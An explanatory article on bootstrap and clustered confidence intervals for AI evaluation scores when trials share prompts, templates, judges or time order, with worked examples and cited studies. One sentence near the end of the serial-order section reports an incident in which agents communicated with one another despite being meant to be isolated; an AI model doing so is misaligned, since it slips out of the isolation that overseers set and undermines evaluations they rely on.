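# Bootstrap confidence intervals for AI evaluation scores when test trials are dependent

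## Evaluation scores, confidence intervals and the bootstrap

An AI evaluation is a test in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The tasks may be maths problems, software bugs, or requests for harmful help that the model should refuse. Each scored attempt is called a trial, and may be one sampled answer, one turn of a conversation, or one complete run of an agent (a model that acts through software over many steps). The evaluation score is usually the plain average of the scores from all trials. If every trial either passes or fails, that average is a pass rate.

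Running the same evaluation twice rarely gives the same score, because language models pick their words partly at random. The score also depends on the choice of prompts, and a different test-writer would have picked different ones. A confidence interval is a range around the score that allows for this chance variation. The bootstrap is one way to compute such a range. It estimates how much a score varies by recomputing it on data sets resampled from the observed one. The ordinary bootstrap and the textbook formula both treat trials as independent, but evaluation trials often are not, for instance when a model answers the same prompt five times.

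### What the score estimates

An interval needs a true value to aim at. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the evaluator drew the questions at random from a super-population, an unseen and unlimited stock of questions of the same kind. The score on question $i$ then splits into two parts, $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's expected score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular answer. The true value is the average of $x$ over the whole stock. With $n$ independent questions, the average score $\bar s$ has variance

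$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma_i^2]}{n},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $\epsilon_i$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the contribution of $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ data noise, because it comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and the contribution of $E[\sigma_i^2]$ prediction noise. Asking each question $K$ times and averaging the answers divides the prediction noise by $K$ and leaves the data noise where it was.

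The alternative is to estimate accuracy on these questions only. Data noise then drops out, since a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions, and only prediction noise remains. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US standards institute NIST of its publication AI 800-3, calls this target benchmark accuracy, and calls accuracy on a wider pool of questions generalized accuracy. The two need different intervals. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score on this benchmark is exactly one half in every run, with no sampling error, but its score on a fresh set of problems could easily be higher or lower.

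Researchers disagree about how often the fixed set is the right target. Wang would reserve it for cases where the specific questions matter in themselves, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of famous open problems. Ye would use it more widely, including for reporting a result on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed bank of items. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also work with a finite population, querying a model on some of a suite's questions to estimate its accuracy on all of them. For most safety claims, the wider target seems more natural. A developer may want to know whether a patch worked on forty known jailbreak prompts, but the public cares about prompts like them. The wider target requires an idealisation, because hardly any benchmark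 is a random sample from a population that anyone could define, and no confidence interval measures how much the test's prompts differ from those that users will send.

The choice of target also determines what counts as dependence. Two answers to the same hard prompt tend to fail together. If the prompt represents others like it, its difficulty is an error that both answers share, so they provide less information than answers to two different prompts. The prompt's difficulty is not an error if the target includes that specific prompt. A fault that spreads from one trial to the next, such as a broken tool in an agent's test environment, correlates their errors under either target.

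### The normal interval

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would have if the whole evaluation were repeated many times. The evaluator usually runs the evaluation only once, so the standard error has to be estimated from that run. If the trials are independent, the estimate is the naive standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual trial scores divided by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of trials.

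The central limit theorem turns the standard error into an interval. It states that the average of $n$ independent draws from one distribution with finite variance comes ever closer to following a normal (bell-shaped) curve as $n$ grows, whatever the distribution of the single draws looks like. A normal curve has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the normal interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A pass-or-fail trial with pass probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Putting the observed pass rate $\hat p$ in place of $p$ gives

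$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If a model passes 80 of 100 trials, the standard error of its pass rate is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$. The 95% margin of error is $1.96 \times 0.04 = 0.078$, so the confidence interval runs from 72.2% to 87.8%. Halving its width would take 400 trials.

Methods for computing confidence intervals are judged by their coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Because coverage can't be measured from a single data set, researchers estimate it by simulation, where they set the true value themselves. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, did this for independent pass-or-fail questions, drawing the true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval had 92.5% coverage, so it missed the true value 7.5%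 of the time instead of 5%, even though the questions were independent.

Choosing the wrong target causes a larger error than that. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. An analyst might pool one model's 495 results as if they came from 495 separate problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for estimating performance on new problems, because five runs on one problem provide much less evidence than single runs on five problems. It was 1.96 times too wide for estimating performance on the same 99 problems. Models passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs, so most of the spread in the pooled data came from stable differences in problem difficulty, which a rerun would reproduce.

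### The ordinary bootstrap

Efron (1979) introduced the bootstrap in *Bootstrap Methods* for cases where no convenient formula exists for a statistic's uncertainty. Ideally, one would rerun the evaluation thousands of times and measure how much the score varies. The bootstrap simulates those reruns on a computer by sampling from the observed data in place of the unknown population.

1. Take the $n$ observed trial scores and give each the same probability, $1/n$.
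2. Draw $n$ scores from them at random, with replacement, so that some trials turn up several times and others not at all. This is one resample.
3. Compute the average of the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000, and keep every average.
5. Sort the averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% percentile interval.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages is the bootstrap standard error. The averages cluster around the observed score, not the true one, so the procedure cannot improve the score, as Hesterberg (2014) stresses in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. It can only indicate how far off the score may be. More resamples reduce only the simulation noise in the interval's two endpoints and do not increase the sample size. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026),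 which reports percentile intervals from 10,000 resamples throughout, states this explicitly and notes that a test set of 45 questions still yields a wide interval.

For the model with 80 passes, each draw in step 2 is a pass with probability 0.8, so the variance of the resampled average is exactly $0.8 \times 0.2/100$, the same as in the formula. Efron used this equality as the simplest example of the method. The percentile interval is about 72% to 88%. Its upper end can be 87% or 88% depending on the random numbers, because the score on a resample of 100 pass-or-fail trials is always a whole percentage. Miller therefore regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions, and would reserve it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. This is hard to dispute when trials are independent and the pass rate is not extreme.

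Dependence is where the sampling scheme gets complicated, and there the ordinary bootstrap offers no protection. The variance of any average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(s_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,s_j)\Big).$$

The naive standard error keeps the first sum and sets the second, the covariances between different trials, to zero. Step 2 has the same effect because the computer draws each score separately, so two scores in a resample are unrelated even if the scores in the original trials were correlated.

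Suppose the 100 trials were 20 prompts with five answers each, and the model passed all five on 16 prompts and failed all five on the other four. The score is still 80%, but as evidence about new prompts, the data amount to 20 observations. The standard error is then about $\sqrt{0.16/20} = 0.089$, and the normal interval runs from 62% to 98%. The pass-rate formula and the ordinary bootstrap would both still give 72% to 88%, however many resamples the bootstrap used.

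Hesterberg's rule is to resample the way the data arose. If the evaluator drew prompts and then sampled answers, step 2 should draw each prompt with all its answers. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, has 1,200 pairs of proposals, in groups of six that share one set of background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs widened the intervals for the four models' abilities by 11% to 27%. The correction was larger on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for shared passages, compared with 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent.

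### Wrong width and wrong shape

The normal interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Either the standard error or the multiplier can be wrong while the other is right. If the calculation ignores dependence between trials, the standard error is wrong, and the interval has the wrong width. If the score's distribution is skewed, or the score moves in coarse steps, 1.96 is the wrong multiplier on at least one side, and the interval has the wrong shape.

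An experiment in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) comes close to isolating the error in interval width. It used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template generates many variants. Qiu scored a small model on repeated draws of 100 problems, taking them from fewer and fewer templates.

| Templates × variants | Actual standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the 95% interval that assumes independence |
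|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 |

The average interval was between 13.4 and 13.8 points wide in every row. Coverage starts above 95% because Qiu drew templates without replacement from a limited pool, which makes the score vary less than the formula assumes. Qiu then multiplied the standard error by a factor based on how similar the variants of one template are, estimated on other questions. With ten templates, this raised the standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the actual spread. Coverage on the concentrated designs returned to between 93% and 98%. The corrected interval was still a normal interval, extending 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the low coverage in this experiment was almost entirely due to the original interval's width.

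The normal interval can have the wrong shape even when every trial is independent. Suppose the true pass rate is 95% and the evaluator runs 100 independent trials. If the model passes 98, the estimated standard error shrinks to 0.014 and the normal interval runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%, missing the true rate. Under the binomial distribution, the interval lies wholly above the true rate in 11.8% of experiments and wholly below it in 0.4%, where each figure should be 2.5%. Coverage is about 88%. Most misses are on the high side because a lucky run both raises the score and shortens the interval. If the model passes all 100 trials, the normal interval has zero width, and so does the bootstrap interval, since every resample is also perfect. Wilson and exact intervals, which use the binomial distribution of the count, still have width in this case.

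Scores on a continuous scale, such as costs or completion times, have the same problem when a few values are very large. Hesterberg examined 1,664 telephone repair times with a long right tail. Despite the large sample, the standard interval fell entirely below the true mean 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. According to Hesterberg, an exponential distribution, which is moderately skewed, requires a sample of roughly 5,000 before the miss rate on each side is within 10% of its target. The percentile interval makes only about a third of the needed correction for skewness. Studentized bootstrap intervals, which resample the estimate's error divided by its own standard error, correct more of it.

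A normal interval with a standard error that allows for dependence corrects the interval's width but not its shape. It also takes little computation, so it is the baseline a bootstrap has to beat. With ten templates in Qiu's data, a bootstrap that resampled whole templates reached 0.85 coverage, compared with 0.51 for the naive interval. The widened normal interval had better coverage than the bootstrap, although its widening factor drew on outside data that the bootstrap did not have. A comparison with the naive interval alone credits the bootstrap for a correction that a better standard error also supplies. The distinctive advantage a bootstrap might offer is a better shape, and only a comparison with a normal interval of the right width can test that.

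## How test trials come to depend on one another

The width of a confidence interval depends on the covariances between trials, which the naive standard error sets to zero. A run of 1,000 trials has 499,500 pairs, too many to estimate each covariance separately, so the evaluator has to use the design of the run to work out which trials are related. In AI evaluations, trials are mostly related in three ways. They can fall into nested groups, such as several samples per prompt or several turns per episode. They can share crossed factors, as when every prompt runs under the same seeds, template or judge. They can also come in a sequence where each trial resembles the ones just before it.

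### Nested groups and the design effect

Trials are nested when each belongs to one group and the groups have nothing else in common. Nesting is usually clear from the labels. For example, "answer 3" to one prompt has no link with "answer 3" to another. If the groups are also independent of one another, each is a cluster.

Suppose an evaluation has $n$ trials in clusters of $m$. Every trial has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two trials in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the intraclass correlation. Each trial then has a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with its $m-1$ partners and zero covariance with all other trials. The sum over pairs has $n(m-1)$ non-zero terms, so the variance of the average is

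$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey sampling. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would produce the same variance. Dependence multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect.

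With 100 prompts, ten samples per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. If the model produces a harmful output in 5% of trials, the naive standard error is 0.69 percentage points and the correct one is 1.33. Using the correct standard error widens the 95% normal interval from 3.6–6.4% to 2.4–7.6%. Drawing more samples per prompt would help very little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by the correlation, here $100/0.3$, or about 333.

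The intraclass correlation is also the share of a single trial's variance that comes from differences between clusters. For repeated answers to a prompt, this is the data noise divided by the sum of data noise and prediction noise. For a test whose questions have pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller calculates a data noise of 1/12 and a prediction noise of 1/6. The correlation is then 1/3, so 0.3 is an ordinary value.

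Correlations between runs on the same question are often higher for agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran search agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of tool use and multi-step reasoning, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining several documents. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. The lowest came from an agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 6.6% of GAIA's hardest questions. An agent built on GPT-5 solved 44.2% of them, with a correlation of 0.63.

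Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation between runs of the same question as a sign of reliability, since the agent's results then depend more on the question than on luck. But a high correlation also means that repeat runs do little to narrow the confidence interval. Their paper also recommends a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.7, the design effect is 45, so that standard error would be nearly seven times too small for a claim about new questions.

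The size of the clusters matters as much as the correlation. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured both in seven collections of agent runs, where several agents or several runs of one agent had attempted the same tasks. Four of the seven show the range:

| Runs | Number of runs | Tasks | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
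|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 |
| Simple web tasks, weaker agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 |
| Tool-use dialogues | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 459 |

The code-repair runs have a higher correlation than the terminal sessions but lose far less, because they average fewer than three runs per task, compared with forty for the terminal sessions. When clusters differ in size, as they do here, Gan and colleagues replace $m$ with an average that gives larger clusters more weight. A plain average would understate the loss, because a trial is more likely to be in a large cluster than in a small one.

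Weak correlation within groups can also make a score less precise. Qiu examined public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs from 12 code repositories. For a typical submitted system, the correlation between two bugs from the same repository was only about 0.035. But the score's standard deviation was 1.25 times as large with 40 bugs from just two repositories as with 40 drawn at random, so the 40 bugs gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

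However, a grouping that predicts the score is a cluster only if a repeat of the evaluation would bring in different groups. Qiu sorted MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, into 35 cells by subject and difficulty level. Intervals that assumed independence had 58% coverage when each simulated test took its problems from 12 randomly chosen cells, and 99% coverage when the mix of cells stayed the same from test to test. The problems in a cell were equally alike in both cases, so the difference in coverage came from whether the cells changed between tests.

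When groupings are nested, the safe choice of cluster is the outermost grouping that a repeat of the test would redraw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) follows this rule by counting a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. In one of its measurements, treating each row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

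### Crossed factors

A factor is crossed with the prompts when the same few values of it recur across all of them, as when the same templates wrap every prompt or the same judges grade the answers to every prompt. The trials then form a table, with prompts as rows and templates or judges as columns. Two trials can share a row, a column or neither. The table cannot be divided into independent clusters, because any division separates some trials that share a prompt, template or judge. If there is only one template, every trial shares it.

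Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of a score into the parts that each factor contributes. With $N$ prompts, $V$ templates and $R$ repeats of each combination, and leaving out the terms for temperature and judge, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}\times\text{template}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NVR}.$$

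The second term is the error from a template making the model do better or worse on prompts in general. It does not contain $N$ or $R$, so only adding more templates can reduce it, not adding more prompts or repeats.

Using a single prompt template makes naive intervals less reliable as an evaluation grows. Suppose a model passes 80% of prompts on average over all reasonable templates, and the choice of template shifts the pass rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 400 prompts under one template, the naive standard error is 2 points, the true one is 2.8, and a nominal 95% interval has 83% coverage. With 10,000 prompts, the naive standard error falls to 0.4 points but the template effect is unchanged, so coverage drops to 30%.

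For the same reason, a factor's share of the variance of a single trial is a poor guide to how much error it adds to the test score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing attributes only 0.5% of the variance to prompt wording. If that 0.5% comes from a shift common to all questions, the wording adds as much error as all other sources combined in a test with one wording and about 200 questions.

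When language models judge responses, grading more responses reduces only some of their errors. A judge may be too strict on one response and too lenient on another, and these errors partly average out. But if a judge is stricter overall, it shifts every score in the same direction, and that error remains however many responses it grades. In a safety test, Messing had three language models grade 141 pairs of a prompt and a response as safe or unsafe, under five wordings of the grading instruction and three temperatures, with eight repeats. Disagreement between judges about particular responses, which partly averages out, made up 44% of the variance, and wording made up about 4%. Intervals that ignored these sources of variance had 80% coverage, compared with 93% after correction. For ratings of political ideology on a five-point scale, coverage was 49% before correction and 93% after.

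Adding judges reduces the error from relying on one, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges. The design effect for a group of nine is then $1 + 8 \times 0.39 = 4.1$, so the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A ten-judge panel in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. In the same paper, tests on sets of 100 response pairs were statistically significant in 79% of sets when each judge's vote counted as a separate observation, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

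As with prompts, whether a shared template or judge is a source of error depends on what the score is meant to estimate. A developer who always deploys a model with one system prompt may care only about results under that prompt. A claim that a model refuses harmful requests is broader, and should not depend on which judge the evaluator picked.

Random seeds can be crossed too. A simulator seed that gives every agent the same slow network or misleading search result affects all the tasks run under it. A seed that controls only how a model picks its words should matter less for a single model's score, because the same random number leads to unrelated words in answers to different prompts.

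### Serial order

In a conversation, each reply depends on what came before it. Separate tasks can also depend on earlier ones if an agent keeps notes or other memory between them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that such an agent is a different test subject from one week to the next, even when nobody has updated it. To look for serial dependence, the evaluator can list the scores in the order the trials were run and correlate each score with the next. This correlation is the lag-1 autocorrelation, written $r$ below.

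The simplest model of serial dependence is first-order: each trial is linked to earlier ones only through the trial just before it. Trials two steps apart then have correlation $r^2$, trials three steps apart have $r^3$, and so on. In a long run, a trial's correlations with all its neighbours on both sides multiply the variance of the average by

$$1+2(r+r^2+r^3+\dots)=\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

The effective sample size is therefore $n(1-r)/(1+r)$. With $r = 0.8$, 200 turns are worth about 22.

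The formula can fail badly if the dependence does not fade in this way. Suppose the topic of a 200-turn conversation gives every pair of turns a correlation of 0.1, however far apart they are. The first-order formula puts the effective sample size at 164 because the correlation at lag 1 is low. But the design effect for one cluster of 200 turns is 20.9, so the true effective sample size is under ten. Estimating the long-run variance, which adds up the covariances at all distances, avoids the first-order assumption but still requires the covariances to fade with distance.

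*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) measured serial dependence in 202 conversations between people and chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of turns. It computed 66 metrics for each turn and tested them for association with labels for manipulative replies. Lag-1 autocorrelation ranged from 0.057, for a measure of how much the text's meaning changes in one turn, to 0.928, for running totals. By the first-order formula, the sample was equivalent to about 10,400 independent turns at the lowest autocorrelation and 435 at the highest.

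When Schessl pooled all the turns as if they were independent, 81 associations between a metric and a label were statistically significant. Only 47 remained significant after two corrections, one using the formula and the other resampling whole conversations. Some of the 34 that dropped out are real. In a separate analysis that held back 50 conversations as a check, 57% of the associations that passed the corrections appeared again, but so did 30% of those that failed. The formula also overcorrects here because it applies to an average. The precision of a correlation between two series depends on the autocorrelation of both, so a correlation loses less precision than an average does unless the labels are as persistent as the metric.

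The corpus is also limited because its conversations came from five German speakers and a language model assigned the labels, though a linguist reviewed the procedure. Conversations by the same person may resemble one another, so even resampling whole conversations could overstate the evidence. Schessl presents the 42% loss as specific to this corpus, so it suggests only that the problem can be large.

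Scores from separate calls to a hosted model can also depend on when the calls are made. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages and moved the average score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that changes in server load caused the rhythms, but they could not observe the servers, and they tested only one problem and one model.

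*GardenBench* (2026), which tests many hosted models every day, found that all their scores moved from day to day over two weeks in August 2026, with no consistent trend. Sampling noise alone would produce some movement, so these figures are weaker evidence of a real rhythm. If the rhythm is real, running an evaluation in one afternoon gives all its trials the same offset, as a shared template does. Spreading the trials over the week would average out the offset.

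Trials can become linked in ways the evaluator did not plan. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated.

### When dependence narrows an interval

Serial dependence inflates the apparent evidence only if the autocorrelation is positive, though Schessl writes that it always does. If high scores tend to follow low ones, errors partly cancel and the average is more precise than the naive standard error implies. With $r = -0.3$, the first-order formula gives 200 trials an effective sample size of about 371. Measures of change from one turn to the next can behave like this, because a turn that scores high by luck makes the change before it look large and the change after it look small.

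The design effect can also fall below 1 when trials in the same group differ more than trials from different groups. Spreading a sample evenly over groups similarly reduces variance. In Qiu's SWE-bench data, taking five bugs from each of eight repositories gave a standard deviation 4% smaller than taking 40 bugs at random. Only ten repositories had enough bugs to be eligible, so each evenly spread sample drew equally from nearly all of them, whereas their shares varied in the random samples.

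A more common case is the comparison of two models on the same prompts. The variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_A-\bar s_B)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar s_A,\bar s_B).$$

If both models find the same prompts hard, the covariance is positive, and a test set that happens to be hard lowers both scores without changing the gap much. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be on separate sets of prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports 40 such comparisons among five small open models. In the median comparison, a calculation that ignored the pairing overstated the number of prompts needed by a factor of 2.15.

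Sharing random seeds can further narrow the interval around the difference between two models' scores. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) let two models use the same random numbers when picking each token (a word or part of a word). Two identical models would then give identical answers, so the difference between their scores would be exactly zero instead of zero only on average. In tests with real models, the method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The proofs that it reduces the variance cover single-token answers, either with two possible answers or with two sufficiently similar models. The models must also share a vocabulary. Sharing seeds does not narrow the interval around each model's own score.

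Pairing does not remove clustering, because one model's advantage may be concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Kotawala measured this on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, by comparing each of the top ten models on a leaderboard with the next one down. Each comparison used the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The median intraclass correlation of these differences within subjects was only 0.001, but subjects average about 859 questions, so the design effect was still 1.88. The largest correlation, 0.036, gave a design effect of 31.5.

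Kotawala calls a gap between two models unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time, using a test at the 5% level. This standard is stricter than statistical significance. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved when questions were treated as independent, and six when the calculation allowed for dependence between questions on the same subject. This correction raised the number of questions needed to resolve the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models from 432 to 13,621, slightly more than the benchmark has. That gap remains significant at the 5% level after the correction, but the 1.9-point gap between the fifth and sixth models does not.

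Whether a gap is resolved also depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half left five gaps unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. Random groups left the original four unresolved, as they should. By Qiu's test for a candidate grouping, allowing for subjects makes sense if the 14 subjects represent a wider range on which the models might be compared, but not if the claim concerns only those 14.

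## Resampling whole prompts, episodes or seeds

When trials fall into independent groups, the ordinary bootstrap only needs to draw whole groups instead of single trials to allow for dependence within groups. Statisticians call this the cluster bootstrap. The closest alternative is a normal interval with a standard error that also allows for clusters, which gives almost the same interval for a plain average over many clusters.

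### The cluster bootstrap

Suppose an evaluation has $G$ clusters, for example 200 prompts with five answers each.

1. Draw $G$ clusters at random, with replacement.
2. Put every trial of each drawn cluster into the resample. A prompt that comes up twice contributes its five scores twice.
3. Recompute the evaluation score on the resample.
4. Repeat these steps, say, 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the scores.

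Resampling whole clusters keeps each cluster's trials together, which preserves the correlation between them. The evaluator does not have to estimate this correlation or assume that it is the same for every pair of trials. The method only requires that the clusters are independent and that a repeat of the evaluation would draw new clusters from the same source.

In the earlier example, where 16 prompts passed every time and four failed every time, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of 60% to 95%. The normal interval with the correct standard error was 62% to 98%. Both are about 35 points wide, but the bootstrap interval is lower because the resampled scores have a longer tail on the low side.

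Small departures from these steps can make the interval inaccurate. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, compares several variants by simulation. A simulated model with 70% accuracy answered 200 inputs five times each, and the engineers repeated the experiment 2,000 times.

| Method | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width (points) |
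|---|---|---|
| Draw inputs, keep all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Draw inputs, keep one random answer from each | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Draw inputs, then redraw five answers within each | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Replace the five answers by the most common one, then draw inputs | 0.0% | 8.9 |
| Normal interval from the inputs' average scores | 94.7% | 5.9 |

Keeping one answer per input makes the interval too wide, because the reported score averages five answers and so varies less than a score based on one. Taking the most common answer produces an interval for majority-vote accuracy, which can't support a claim about single answers. If a model is right 70% of the time and there are two possible answers, a majority vote over five attempts is right 84% of the time.

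When clusters differ in size, the number of trials varies between resamples, so step 3 has to recompute both total passes and total trials, then divide passes by trials to get the score. Averaging the cluster averages would instead give every prompt equal weight, which produces a different score if hard prompts have more trials than easy ones.

The clusters come from labels, so the order of the trials doesn't affect the result. The method therefore suits prompts, which are usually listed in arbitrary order in a test file. The moving-block bootstrap, covered in the next section, instead draws runs of consecutive trials and assumes that dependence fades with the distance between trials. If an evaluator goes through 200 prompts five times, two answers to the same prompt are at least 200 trials apart, so a block of ten never contains both and block resampling misses their correlation. Sorting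 the trials by prompt would change the moving-block interval without changing the score.

### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends handling clusters with a formula instead. Let $e_{i,c}$ be the difference between the score of trial $i$ in cluster $c$ and the overall average $\bar s$. The square of the clustered standard error is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i\neq j}e_{i,c}\,e_{j,c}.$$

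The added sum estimates the covariances that the naive standard error leaves out, but only for pairs in the same cluster. MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10.

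For a plain average, the clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap measure the same thing. Suppose all clusters have the same size, and let $\bar s_c$ be the average score in cluster $c$. Apart from a negligible factor of $n/(n-1)$ in the naive part, the terms in Miller's formula combine into squares:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_i e_{i,c}\Big)^2=\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_c(\bar s_c-\bar s)^2.$$

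A resampled score is the average of $G$ independent draws from the observed cluster averages. One draw has variance $\frac{1}{G}\sum_c(\bar s_c-\bar s)^2$, and averaging $G$ draws divides this by $G$, which gives the same expression. With many clusters, the central limit theorem makes the resampled scores nearly normal, so their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles fall close to 1.96 standard errors from the centre. In Indeed's table, the coverage of the cluster bootstrap and the normal interval differs by half a percentage point, which is about the size of the simulation error.

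The bootstrap is more useful for scores that are not plain averages. Indeed's engineers also applied it to Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. They knew of no clean formula for kappa with repeated answers. Coverage was 94.3% with 200 inputs and five answers each. *What Proves You Wrong* estimates each model's ability from pairwise comparisons and refits the whole ranking model on each resample. The most common ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. A clustered formula for the abilities would not have shown the ranking's stability as directly.

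### Resampling within clusters as well

A hierarchical bootstrap draws prompts with replacement, then redraws each drawn prompt's answers with replacement, to imitate a repeat of the evaluation with new prompts and new answers. The second step counts the random variation in answers again, because the observed prompt averages already include it. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, tasks with identical true pass probabilities can still have different observed pass rates after a limited number of attempts.

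Write $\sigma_B^2$ for the data noise, between prompts, and $\sigma_W^2$ for the prediction noise, between answers to one prompt. With $G$ prompts and $m$ answers each, the score has variance $(\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/m)/G$. With many prompts, drawing whole prompts estimates all of this. The second stage adds the variance of redrawing $m$ answers from the $m$ observed, so the hierarchical bootstrap estimates

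$$\frac{1}{G}\Big(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{m}+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{m}\Big).$$

The last term counts most of the within-prompt variation a second time. Indeed's simulation had an intraclass correlation of only 0.025, so nearly all the variance was within prompts. At that correlation, the formula makes the interval 31% too wide, which matches the widths in the table. At a correlation of 0.7, which some agents have, the interval would be only 3% too wide.

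*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-developed example of the method in AI evaluation. Its benchmark tests agents on 15 mobile apps, each with several scenarios, such as sending a payment. Each scenario has many configurations, which differ in data, appearance and starting screen, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. The bootstrap keeps the 15 apps fixed because the benchmark's developers chose them by hand. Within each app, it resamples scenarios, then configurations, then attempts. The interval therefore applies to new scenarios in these apps but not to new apps.

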